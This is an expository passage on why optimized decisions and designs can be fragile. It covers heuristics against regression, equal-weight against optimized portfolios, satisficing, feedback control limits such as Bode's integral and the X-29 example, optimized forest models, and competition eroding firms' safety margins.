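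Suppose a stock returns 0.5% a month more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. One forecaster uses the average of the last n months, which has no bias and a variance of 25/n. Another always guesses zero, which has a squared bias of 0.25 and no variance. With fewer than 100 months of data, guessing zero is more accurate on average.

At 100 months the two forecasters have equal error, and a third who predicts half the sample average has half as much. Giving the data partial weight is better here than trusting it fully or ignoring it. But the best fraction depends on the true average, which the forecaster is trying to estimate.

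The same reasoning applies to a model that weights every predictor equally. Collins explains in *Model complexity* that such a model is biased but varies less from sample to sample than multiple regression, which estimates a separate weight for each predictor. On these grounds, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) argue in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* against the common assumption that heuristics, or rules of thumb, save effort but reduce accuracy.

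### Take-the-best against regression

Take-the-best is a heuristic for deciding which of two objects scores higher on some measure. It ranks yes-or-no cues by validity, which is how often the object with the cue scores higher when the other object lacks it. The agent checks the most valid cue first. If only one object has that cue, the agent picks that object and stops. Otherwise, the agent moves to the next cue.

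*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with homelessness in American cities. The most valid cue is rent control, with a validity of 90%. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so an agent following the rule correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with more homelessness per head. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had it, so the agent looks at the next cue, a low rate of vacant housing, and correctly picks Chicago. Between New York and Chicago, the agent wrongly picks New York because that city had rent control, and never checks other cues that might correct the mistake.

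Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best in 1999 on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, rainfall and school dropout rates. They compared it with multiple regression, an equal-weight rule that counts the cues in each object's favor, and Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. The datasets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. In the homelessness test, each method learned from a random half of the cities and predicted which city in each pair from the other half had the higher homelessness rate. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives the averages across the 20 problems.

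| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fits best but loses nine points on new data, while each of the others loses four. This is overfitting. It is also an example of the optimizer's curse, because regression picks the weights that look best on the sample, and some of their apparent advantage is luck.

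Another test isolates the effect of optimizing. Take-the-best ranks cues without accounting for overlap between them, so its order is usually not the best one for the sample. Researchers randomly split 83 German cities in half 100 times, and each time tried every possible order of nine cues to find the one that worked best on one half. On average, those orders predicted the other half less accurately than take-the-best's simple ranking did.

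Minimalist is the simplest of the four methods and does worst, so these results don't show that simpler is always better. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that a Bayesian network, which estimates the dependencies between cues and took days of computing, predicted up to three percentage points better than take-the-best on average. In the homelessness test, regression did not get the full data, because researchers had split five of the six cues at the median, which discards information that regression could have used.

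The structure of the problem and the amount of data largely determine which method wins. If each cue matters more than all the less important ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, no weighted sum can beat take-the-best. Four of the 20 problems had this structure. Take-the-best usually beats equal weights when there are few cues relative to the number of objects. Equal weights do better when there are many cues, because many weak cues can correct the mistakes of a strong one. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that take-the-best nearly always outperforms the more complex methods when there is only a small sample of cities to learn from.

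People can learn from feedback whether a simple rule suits the problem they face. In an experiment that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Their choices came to resemble take-the-best more when feedback mostly agreed with it, and less when feedback mostly agreed with a weighted sum of all the cues.

### Equal weights against optimized portfolios

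In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best trade-off between expected return and variance. His method needs the expected return and variance of each asset and the covariance of each pair, which comes to 350 numbers for 25 assets. The naive alternative, which economists call the 1/N rule, needs none of these numbers because the investor puts an equal share in each of the N assets.

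In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the 1/N rule, which weights all assets equally, with 14 other models on seven datasets of monthly returns. Several of the models included corrections for estimation error. According to an earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), each model used the previous 120 months of data to estimate its inputs and choose a portfolio each month, and the researchers recorded that portfolio's return the following month. None of the models was consistently better than the 1/N rule in risk-adjusted return or in the amount of trading required.

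They measured performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The draft gives these monthly ratios for Markowitz's method without corrections. The "in hindsight" column shows the ratio it would have achieved if the investor had known the whole period's average returns and covariances in advance.

| Dataset | Optimized, in hindsight | Optimized, in practice | Equal weights |
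|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US portfolios by size and value, with four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

A small example shows how Markowitz's method can fail when an estimate is slightly wrong. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor overestimates the first asset's return by one point, at 9%, the method treats the error as a real difference in returns. It puts 635% of the investor's money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means selling borrowed holdings of the second to buy more of the first. The estimated return of this portfolio is about 14%, but its true expected return is still 8%, and its volatility is about 26% instead of 20%.

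Designing a portfolio for the worst case was not enough to fix this. One of the models DeMiguel and colleagues considered is a maxmin rule that allows for a set of possible expected returns. Their version amounts to a blend of Markowitz's portfolio and the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, and it did not outperform equal weights. Models that used no estimates of expected returns and excluded short selling did better than most, which fits their finding that errors in estimating expected returns account for most of the lost performance.

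They also derived how much data an optimizer needs. If the covariances are known and only the expected returns have to be estimated, Markowitz's method overtakes equal weights on average once the number of months exceeds

N / (S² − E²),

where S is the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and E that of the equal-weight portfolio. With 25 assets and values that resemble the US stock market, S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, the formula gives about 3,090 months, or more than 250 years. With 50 assets it gives twice as many. If S is 0.40 and E is 0.20, 25 assets need only about 17 years. Estimating the covariances as well adds to these figures.

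In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes Gigerenzer's popular version of this result, that optimization needs "about five hundred years" of data, but finds the underlying research less clear-cut. Needing that much data can mean that optimization has little to gain over equal weights. In one of the draft's simulations with 50 assets, optimization needs more than 13,000 years of data, but equal weights already achieve 99% of the best possible Sharpe ratio. Equal weights do far worse when the simulated assets carry much more asset-specific risk. With ten such assets, the Markowitz investor is ahead with 30 years of data.

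### The case for optimizing with better inputs

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 with *In Defense of Optimization*, in which they blamed the inputs. After a bad decade for stocks, an optimizer that takes its expected returns from a short recent sample will use the unreasonable forecast that stocks will keep losing money. They found that optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the expected returns came from longer samples, or even from simple but plausible assumptions.

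This is a good defense of optimization, but the point about data still holds. Like guessing zero for the stock, their plausible assumptions work because they add a little bias and remove a lot of variance. The dispute is then over whether an investor should simplify the inputs or the rule.

Later researchers have proposed intermediate rules. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) favors models that use each asset's volatility but ignore the correlations between assets. Equal risk contribution sets the weights so that every asset adds the same risk to the portfolio. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) included this rule when it repeated the 2009 study with data up to 2023 and deducted trading costs. Equal risk contribution beat equal weights more often than any other rule did, but usually by little. On industry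 portfolios, for example, its Sharpe ratio was 0.231, against 0.221 for equal weights.

Gelmini and Uberti found more wins for optimization than the original study had, which they attribute to more volatile markets. On one dataset of 24 assets, even Markowitz's uncorrected method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal weights, but on the industry portfolios its ratio was 0.06, against 0.22 for equal weights. No rule won on every dataset and measure.

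Someone who tries many rules on a few datasets and publishes the winner is also exposed to the optimizer's curse. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li raises this concern about 13 rules whose proponents claim they beat equal weights, and designs a test that pools performance across many datasets.

### Satisficing and robust satisficing

Equal weighting and take-the-best simplify how an agent evaluates its options. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s that agents also simplify the search for options. A satisficer sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. Simon thought agents often have no alternative to satisficing. Todd and Gigerenzer point out that a best move exists in every chess position, but no person or computer can calculate it in a reasonable time.

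Suppose someone is looking for an apartment. Apartment values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each viewing takes 2 points off the result, and the searcher can't go back to an apartment they have turned down. If they take the first apartment worth at least 80, they need five viewings on average and end up with an apartment worth 90 on average, for a net result of 80. No other standard does better. A standard of 60 or 90 gives 75, so a satisficer who misses the best standard by this much still does nearly as well.

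Robust satisficing applies the idea to errors in a model. The agent sets a standard for the result and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in the agent's estimates and still meet that standard. This reverses maxmin, in which the agent fixes the range of errors instead of the standard. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed robust satisficing, and his *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2020) cover Smith and Winkler's argument.

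An agent choosing between Narrow and Hedged, as before, estimates that model A is 80% likely. If the agent requires an expected payoff of 75, Hedged meets that standard as long as A is at least 50% likely, while Narrow meets it only if A is at least about 61% likely. The estimate can therefore be too high by 30 percentage points with Hedged but only 19 with Narrow, so the agent chooses Hedged. If the agent requires 77, the thresholds are 70% for Hedged and about 63% for Narrow, so the agent chooses Narrow. Robust satisficing does not always favor the cautious option, because a slightly higher required payoff can reverse the choice.

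One weakness is that the agent measures errors from its own estimate. If the true probability of A is 30%, being safe against an error of 30 points doesn't help. A defender of maximization can also point out that a maximizer who cared only about meeting the standard would make the same choice in this example. Whatever that maximizer believes about the true probability of A, it must consider that probability at least as likely to exceed 50% as to exceed 61%.

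### Heuristics as strong priors or as cheap computation

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and the equal-weight rule are limiting cases of Bayesian inference. For the equal-weight rule, the agent's prior is that all the cues matter equally. With a prior of zero strength, the data alone determine the weights, and the result is ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, the weights move closer together, and in the limit they are equal whatever the data.

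In simulations by Parpart and colleagues, models between the two extremes predicted best, as did the forecaster who took half the sample average. They conclude that ignoring information has no advantage of its own, and that heuristics do well when their built-in assumptions are close to the truth. If they are right, the tests above compared regression, which relies too much on the sample, with heuristics that rely on it too little, and left out the better methods in between.

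This supports the maximizer's side, but a rule can match an extreme prior without anyone holding that prior. Nobody is certain that all cues matter equally, and a real Bayesian would drop that belief after enough contrary evidence. An agent that still weights all cues equally after a million observations is following a rule, even if its early choices looked like inference.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) reinterprets heuristics as the best use of limited computation. On this account, a rational agent uses the decision procedure with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of running it. The apartment hunter with a standard of 80 is an example, because no other standard gives a better result once the cost of viewings is counted. The peahen described in *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) may be another. She inspects only three or four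 peacocks and picks the one with the most eyespots.

Todd and Gigerenzer had rejected this kind of account twenty years earlier. To find the best stopping point, an agent has to know the costs and benefits of further search, which can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem. The apartment hunter, for example, would need to know the distribution of apartment values. The objection holds for an agent that calculates its own best heuristic. It is weaker if evolution or learning found the heuristic and the agent merely uses it, but then the process that shaped the agent did the maximizing, as it did with the seeds.

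Resource rationality can also explain almost any shortcut after the fact, because researchers can assume whatever amount of time or effort for thinking makes the shortcut look optimal. It becomes testable when they measure that time or effort independently. An agent that uses a shortcut to save computation should use it less when computation takes less time or effort, whereas one that uses it to avoid overfitting should keep it until there is more data.

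### What more data and computation change

More data weakens the case for simple rules. Variance falls as the sample grows, but the bias of a fixed rule stays the same, so in a stable environment a flexible method eventually predicts better. This happens sooner when the flexible method has less to estimate and the simple rule is more biased. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much a method has to estimate, since large neural networks can have more parameters than training examples and still predict well. If the environment changes, old observations may mislead, so even a long record may contain little useful data. Todd and Gigerenzer expect simple heuristics to cope better with such changes because the most important cues tend to stay important.

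More computation can support either hedging or maximizing. An agent can use it to average over many models or to find the right strength for a prior, as the intermediate models of Parpart and colleagues require. It can also search more options with the same imperfect estimates. If the options' true values vary as much as the errors do, the apparent best of ten is on average 1.09 units better than a typical option, and the apparent best of a thousand is 2.29 units better. The average overestimate of the chosen option's value rises by the same amount, so an agent that searches more widely falls further short of its expectations but still gets a better option on average.

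That result assumes normally distributed errors. If very large errors are much more common than very good options, the highest of a thousand estimates is probably high because of a large error, and that option may be little better than one picked at random.

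## Why optimized control systems and designs are fragile

An agent with an inaccurate model can make up for some of the model's errors through feedback, which means observing the results of its actions and adjusting. For example, a heating system designed for a well-insulated house will still keep a drafty one warm if a thermostat turns the heating on whenever the temperature falls. Feedback allows good performance with a rough model, but it has limits that engineers can calculate, and a controller that is optimal for one model may tolerate almost no error in that model.

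### Feedback and the sensitivity function

Suppose a gust would raise an airplane's nose by one degree if nothing opposed it. A controller measures the deviation and moves the control surfaces to reduce it. If each degree of remaining deviation produces a correction of L degrees, the deviation settles at

S = 1 / (1 + L).

With L = 9, only a tenth of a degree remains.

Both L and S depend on how fast the disturbance varies, so engineers call S the sensitivity function. The correction arrives in time to counter a slow disturbance, but the sensors, computers and motors lag behind a fast one. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the disturbance, which makes L negative. If L is −0.5, S is 2 and the feedback doubles the disturbance. Similarly, when shower water takes several seconds to respond to the tap, people keep overcorrecting, and the water swings between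 too hot and too cold.

At L = −1, S is infinite, and an oscillation can sustain itself without outside disturbance. In general, L is a complex number that represents both the size and the timing of the correction, and its distance from −1 is 1/|S|. The higher the peak of |S| across frequencies, the closer the loop comes to instability.

### Bode's integral

The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that no controller can keep |S| low at every frequency. In the form that also covers unstable systems, his integral is

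∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles),

where ω is the frequency in radians per second. An unstable pole is a rate at which part of the system runs away if nothing controls it. With a pole at 6 radians per second, a small deviation grows as e^(6t) and doubles about every 0.12 seconds. (If a pole is a complex number, only its real part counts.) When nothing in the loop is unstable by itself, the right-hand side is zero.

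The theorem requires the loop as a whole to be stable. Its parts must be linear, meaning that twice the input gives twice the output, and must not change over time. The controller can react only to what has already happened. The loop's response must also fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω², as it does when the system and the controller both have limited bandwidth. Every controller that meets these conditions obeys the integral, regardless of how it was designed.

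The logarithm is negative where feedback damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and in a stable system the negative and positive parts must cancel. A controller that halves all disturbances up to 10 radians per second could offset this by doubling disturbances over another band of the same width, or by amplifying them by 7% over a band ten times as wide. In *Respect the Unstable*, the text of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares the designer to someone digging a ditch who has to pile the earth somewhere.

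A designer can spread the amplification thinly over a very wide band only by knowing accurately how the loop behaves across the whole band, and physical systems become unpredictable at high frequencies as structures bend and motors lag. Stein calls the range of frequencies where the model is reliable the available bandwidth, and nearly all the damping and amplification has to fit inside it.

If the available bandwidth is Ω and there is one unstable pole p, the lowest possible peak of |S| is about exp(πp/Ω). The controller reaches this minimum by keeping |S| at that level across the band. Stein's example is a person balancing a stick on one hand. A stick of length ℓ with its weight at the top has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. People can control movements up to about two cycles per second, and setting Ω to this limit (12.6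 radians per second) gives the following values.

| Length of stick | Unstable pole (radians per second) | Lowest possible peak of S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 50 cm | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 11.9 |

With the shortest stick, the loop is so close to instability that a tiny imperfection in the person's movements makes it fall.

### The margin left for the X-29

The X-29 was an American research airplane with forward-swept wings. Its designers wanted it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, because a stable airplane needs a tail that pushes down against the lift. The center of lift moves forward at lower speeds, so the airplane became much more unstable there, with a pole as high as 6 radians per second. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. Fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate limited the available bandwidth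 to about 40 radians per second.

The lowest possible peak of |S| is therefore about exp(6π/40), or 1.6. At this level, L never comes closer than 1/1.6 = 0.62 to the point of instability. Engineers usually express such a margin as the extra lag that would make the loop unstable, called the phase margin. Here it is

2 × arcsin(1 / (2 × 1.6)) ≈ 36°.

At 20 radians per second, 36° is a delay of about 0.03 seconds. Military standards required 45°, which needs the peak to be at most about 1.31. With the same pole, this would take about 70 radians per second of available bandwidth.

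A flat |S| of 1.6 also means that the controller does not damp disturbances at any frequency. The designers wanted good control of slow movements up to about 3 radians per second, which raises the lowest achievable peak of |S| to about 1.73 (Stein gives roughly 1.75). The best phase margin he found for a realistic version was 35°. Several teams had used modern optimization methods to look for an acceptable controller, and according to Stein, these methods obscured the limit until late in the design. The airplane flew only because its makers got an exemption from the standard, though it then completed 374 test flights without incident.

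These calculations also assume that the controls can move as far and as fast as the controller commands. When they can't, a large enough disturbance will overwhelm any controller of an unstable system. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989 after its control surfaces reached their maximum speed and its oscillations grew.

Stein interprets the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 in the same terms, while stressing that his account is simplified. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. The controls held the power steady at 200 megawatts for a while, but only because the operators had withdrawn control rods until six to eight remained in the reactor, when the rules required at least 30. The operators could not tell from the steady power how much margin was left. When the steam increased during a test, the controller inserted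 all the rods available to it at full speed, but this was too little and too slow.

Spare equipment protects against a different kind of failure. The X-29 had three digital control channels, so two could outvote a third that failed. If each channel fails independently with a probability of one in a thousand during a flight, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. But identical channels share design errors, so a single error can make all three fail together. The X-29 therefore also carried three analog backup channels, which used much simpler control rules.

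### Optimal control with and without full measurement

An engineer can assign a penalty to each deviation and each use of the controls, then find the controller with the lowest expected total penalty. When the system is linear and the penalties are quadratic, this controller is the linear-quadratic regulator. It requires the system's full state as input, meaning every position, speed and other variable in the model.

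The optimal regulator is also robust if it can measure all of these. It stays stable if the motors deliver any strength above half of what the model assumes, or if the loop lags by up to 60° more than expected. |S| never exceeds 1 at any frequency. This doesn't contradict Bode's integral, because the ideal regulator's loop response falls off only as 1/ω, too slowly for the theorem to apply. The guarantee depends on the loop behaving as modeled even at very high frequencies.

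A controller usually has to estimate some of the state from noisy measurements. The optimal estimator for a linear system with normally distributed noise is the Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the model and the commands already sent, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The regulator treats the estimate as the true state, which is optimal if the model is right. Engineers call the combination an LQG regulator. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed margins.

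John Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, one measurement and one control input. Let q be the weight the designer puts on deviations relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the random disturbances in the model. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop is unstable if the ratio of the motor's true strength to its assumed strength is above 1 + 1/(df) or below 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df).

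| q and σ | Extra strength that causes instability | Lost strength that causes instability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

At the largest settings, a controller that is optimal for the model becomes unstable if the motor is a hundredth of a percent stronger than the model assumes. The filter's predictions are based on the nominal strength, and the high gains magnify the resulting errors. Engineers had often thought these settings made a controller less sensitive. Doyle adds that stable systems can also have vanishingly small stability margins. He suggests designing the filter as if the system had extra noise, which makes the filter suboptimal for the stated model but may improve the margins.

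This controller was designed as if the motor's strength were known exactly. A defender of maximization can correctly reply that if the designer had included a probability distribution for the strength, the optimal controller would have been more cautious. But including such distributions helps only with errors the designer thought of.

### What H-infinity control gives up

In the 1980s, control theorists developed H-infinity control, which minimizes the peak response to disturbances across all frequencies instead of the average response. The peak matters because the effect of a model error can enter the loop in the same way as a disturbance. If the peak response is M, the loop stays stable for any such error smaller than 1/M.

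The loss in average performance can be calculated easily for a system with a single variable x that grows at a rate of 1 without control. The controller measures x exactly and applies a correction of k times x. If the penalty is x² plus the square of the correction, its average under random disturbances of unit strength is (1 + k²) / (2(k − 1)). The peak response of x and the correction together is √(1 + k²) / (k − 1).

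| Gain k | Average cost | Peak response | Size of model error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.41 | 2.41 | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 4.17 | 1.18 | 0.85 |

A gain of 2.41 gives the lowest average cost. Raising the gain to 3 increases the average cost by less than 4% and the tolerated error by about 17%. Further protection raises the average cost more steeply, and at a gain of 7 it is 73% above the minimum. The example omits bandwidth limits, which make high gains dangerous in practice.

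Designers rarely minimize the peak of |S| alone, since for the X-29 this would give a flat |S| of 1.6, which damps nothing. They give more weight to the frequencies where performance matters and bound how wrong the model may be at each frequency. As with maxmin expected utility, the result depends on the width of that bound, and the guarantee covers only systems within it. Bode's integral also constrains H-infinity controllers, so they can shift amplification between frequencies but not remove it.

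### The optimized forest

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson proposed that designs outside control engineering are fragile for similar reasons. Their example is a forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterward.

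If trees are placed at random, yield rises with planting until about 59% of the cells are filled. Beyond that, most of the trees belong to one connected mass that a single spark can destroy. A designed forest can be much denser because rows of empty cells serve as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle used a 32 by 32 grid where sparks were far more common in one corner than elsewhere, and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This raised the yield above 90% and left many firebreaks where sparks were common and large unbroken patches of trees where sparks were rare.

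To see the tradeoff in a simpler forest, suppose 95% of sparks land in the western half and the forester can divide the forest into at most 20 patches, with patches of equal size within each half.

| Patches in the west and east | Average loss as planned | Average loss if the spark pattern reverses | Largest possible fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 4 | 3.6% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| 13 and 7 | 4.0% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
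| 10 and 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The division into sixteen and four is the best for the expected sparks but by far the worst if the sparks move east. Carlson and Doyle describe their optimized forests as robust to the hazards the designer planned for and highly sensitive to others. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through to the next patch. A random forest's yield hardly changes when one tree moves or the sparks follow another pattern, but it is much lower to begin with.

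They also point out that engineers can protect against such flaws by accepting less than the highest yield. In the small forest above, moving three patches from west to east adds 0.4 percentage points to the average loss but removes more than half of the extra loss from a reversal.

### A risk-averse forester

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argue in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that the problem comes from the objective of maximizing average yield. Even when the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks fall as expected, they say, this objective leads to disastrous fires more often than anyone used to normal distributions would expect. In the two-dimensional version of the model, the chance of a fire larger than a given size falls with the 3/2 power of that size, so a fire ten times as large is only about 32 times as rare.

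They gave the forester a risk-averse utility function instead. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the utility is

(1 − s)^α / α.

With α = 1, this is the same as maximizing average yield. With α = −3, losing half the forest is eight times as bad as no loss, losing 90% is a thousand times as bad, and total loss is infinitely bad. The best design then has smaller patches where sparks are rare, and the largest fires disappear from the distribution.

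On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 for the risk-neutral forester, 0.900 for a risk-averse one with α = −3, and 0.888 for one with α = −5. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss from risk aversion could be larger in other models, and it can be much larger in engineering. In an example in *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025), reducing the probability of failure tenfold made the quantity that the designer was minimizing 4.13 times as large.

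The risk-averse forester is still an expected-utility maximizer, so this result counts against the idea that maximizing inevitably produces fragile designs. But the forester still uses one probability distribution for the sparks. Newman and colleagues only conjecture that the risk-averse design also copes better with a changed spark pattern or a broken firebreak, because its largest patches are smaller. They leave open whether evolution would maximize yield or, over long periods, favor the risk-averse design because it survives rare events.

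*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) models the forest as divided among many self-interested owners, who each plant their own part. As the number of owners grows, the forest becomes more uniform, its protection follows the pattern of lightning less closely, and large fires become relatively more common. The forest still remains considerably robust, partly because neighboring owners end up cooperating without any agreement.

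### Feedback limits in a living cell

*Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) applied control theory to glycolysis, in which cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. Biologists had known since the 1960s that the chemicals involved sometimes oscillate, but not whether the oscillations had a function.

Glycolysis consumes two molecules of ATP in its early steps and produces four later. So when ATP runs low, a cell that speeds up the first steps loses even more ATP before it gains any. The cell controls the process through feedback, with ATP inhibiting an enzyme near the start. Stronger inhibition keeps ATP closer to its normal level when demand changes, but it also makes the loop more prone to oscillate because the response is delayed.

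In the simplest version of Chandra and colleagues' model, a 10% rise in demand lowers ATP by about 10%/(h − 1), where h is the strength of the feedback. The loop is stable only if h − 1 is between zero and k, the rate of the later reactions. With k = 3, feedback of 2 leaves ATP 10% short, and feedback of 3 leaves it 5% short but makes it fluctuate more before it settles. Feedback of 4 would reduce the shortfall to 3.3%, but the loop is then at the limit of stability and oscillates. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations are a side effect of this tradeoff between a smaller shortfall and stability, and have no purpose of their own.

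The cell can loosen the limit by raising k, but this requires making more enzyme for the later steps. ATP also inhibits a second enzyme further along, which makes the loop more stable but requires a more complex enzyme. Chandra and colleagues prove that some amplification remains even if an arbitrarily complex linear controller replaces the feedback on the first enzyme. Under their formula, the peak of |S| is at least about 1.55 when k = 3 and the second enzyme has no feedback. Adding that feedback at a strength of 1 lowers the bound to about 1.37.

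Chandra and colleagues also tried to create the worst conditions in yeast by growing cells on ethanol, starving them briefly and then switching them to glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated before settling, as the model suggested, while cells grown on glucose did not. No single cell kept oscillating. Sustained oscillations in yeast have appeared only in cell extracts and dense suspensions, which the single-cell model doesn't fully explain. The experiments are consistent with the theory, but they acknowledge that such a simple model can make only limited quantitative predictions.

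### How far the theorems reach

For linear feedback systems, the tradeoff between performance and robustness is a theorem. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives analytical and numerical evidence for a related tradeoff, in which large networks with linear dynamics cannot maximize both their robustness to changes in their connections and their ability to respond to signals or transmit information.

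But Bode's integral applies equally to controllers that nobody optimized. A poorly designed controller can also have a high peak of |S| and poor damping, so the integral is not a reason to leave a system unoptimized. Doyle's 1978 counterexample proves only that optimality for a model does not guarantee a stability margin. Many LQG regulators have good margins, and in theory the optimal regulator with full state measurement always does.

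In *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle (2002) make the much broader claim that highly structured design and "robust yet fragile" behavior are inevitably linked in biology and engineering. The evidence consists of models and examples. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) looked for the pattern in three models of cell division and linked the fragile mechanisms to the targets of drugs in cancer trials. Carlson and Doyle said that their forest model does not realistically represent any specific system. Real forest fires follow a different distribution, in which a fire ten times as large is only about three times as rare.

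The argument is an analogy when applied to agents in general. An agent that plans can look ahead, gather information, revise its model or decline to act, and no known theorem shows that it has a fixed total of sensitivity to distribute. Chandra and colleagues note that even within control theory, organisms can greatly relax the limits by anticipating regular changes such as day and night, or by seeing or hearing trouble before it arrives.

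The analogy does identify a plausible danger. An optimizer will use up a margin that its objective and model give no value if doing so improves the score even slightly. How much this matters depends on which errors occur and what must be sacrificed to protect against them, and the forest and the X-29 differ greatly on both. Doyle advised engineers to test the margins of each design. Animals and trained neural networks usually have no agreed model from which to calculate a margin, so researchers have to change the conditions and measure how much performance falls.

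## When competition removes the safety margin

Competition can remove a safety margin even if no firm optimizes anything. Spare capacity costs money every year, so firms that keep it grow more slowly than firms that don't. The shock that would justify the expense may come so late that few firms still have spare capacity. This is the main reason to doubt that selection favors robustness.

### Lean and Cautious

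Suppose two firms, Cautious and Lean, start at the same size. Cautious keeps spare machines and extra stock, which slow its growth, so its size relative to Lean's falls by 2% each year. Each year there is a 1% chance of a shock that destroys Lean and leaves Cautious unharmed. The chance that Lean survives t years is 0.99^t, and if it does, Cautious is 0.98^t of Lean's size.

| Years | Chance of no shock so far | Size of Cautious relative to Lean |
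|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 35 | 70% | 49% |
| 69 | 50% | 25% |
| 114 | 32% | 10% |
| 228 | 10% | 1% |

The median wait for the shock is 69 years, and by then Cautious is about a quarter of Lean's size.

Lean also has the larger expected size, because a 1% chance of losing everything reduces average size by less than a certain 2% loss. A firm that maximized expected size would drop its spare capacity whenever the yearly chance of the shock was below 2%. In the long run Cautious does better, because a single shock multiplies Lean's size by zero, which makes its geometric mean zero. Lean is certain to fail eventually, leaving Cautious as the only survivor, however small it has become.

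This assumes that the shock hits all lean firms at once. If thousands of lean firms each face a separate 1% chance of a ruinous warehouse fire instead, the risk is individual, as it is for seeds scattered across many valleys. Lean firms as a group then gain about 1% a year on cautious ones indefinitely.

### Bankruptcy, entry, rescue and short horizons

A small firm may not be able to wait. Suppose Cautious goes bankrupt once it has shrunk to a fraction s of Lean's size, because it can no longer match Lean's prices. If p is the yearly chance of the shock and c is the yearly cost of spare capacity, the chance that Cautious fails before the shock comes is about

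s^(p/c).

With p at 1% and c at 2%, this is the square root of s. Cautious fails first 71% of the time if it cannot survive at half Lean's size, and 50% of the time if it cannot survive at a quarter. If the shock came once every 25 years on average, the exponent would be 2 and these chances would fall to about 25% and 6%. The outcome depends largely on how often shared shocks come relative to how fast competition shrinks the cautious firm. When Cautious fails first, the next shock destroys Lean too.

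Suppose that after every shock investors quickly fund enough new lean firms to take half the market. The cautious firms' share then falls from half until the next shock, and over many cycles it averages 1 − π/4, or about 21%. Lean firms therefore hold most of the market most of the time, even though none of them lasts.

Rescue weakens the advantage of caution even more. A shock once a century that leaves a firm with 13% of its size reduces long-run growth as much as losing 2% a year, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13. If a government or creditor reliably saves more than 13% of Lean, Lean outgrows Cautious even in the long run.

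Managers with short careers have another reason to choose Lean's strategy. Someone who runs a firm for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before the shock, and keeping spare capacity would make the firm almost 10% smaller by then. Twenty years without a shock is also only weak evidence that the risk has gone, because a run that long is 82% likely even when the yearly risk is 1%.

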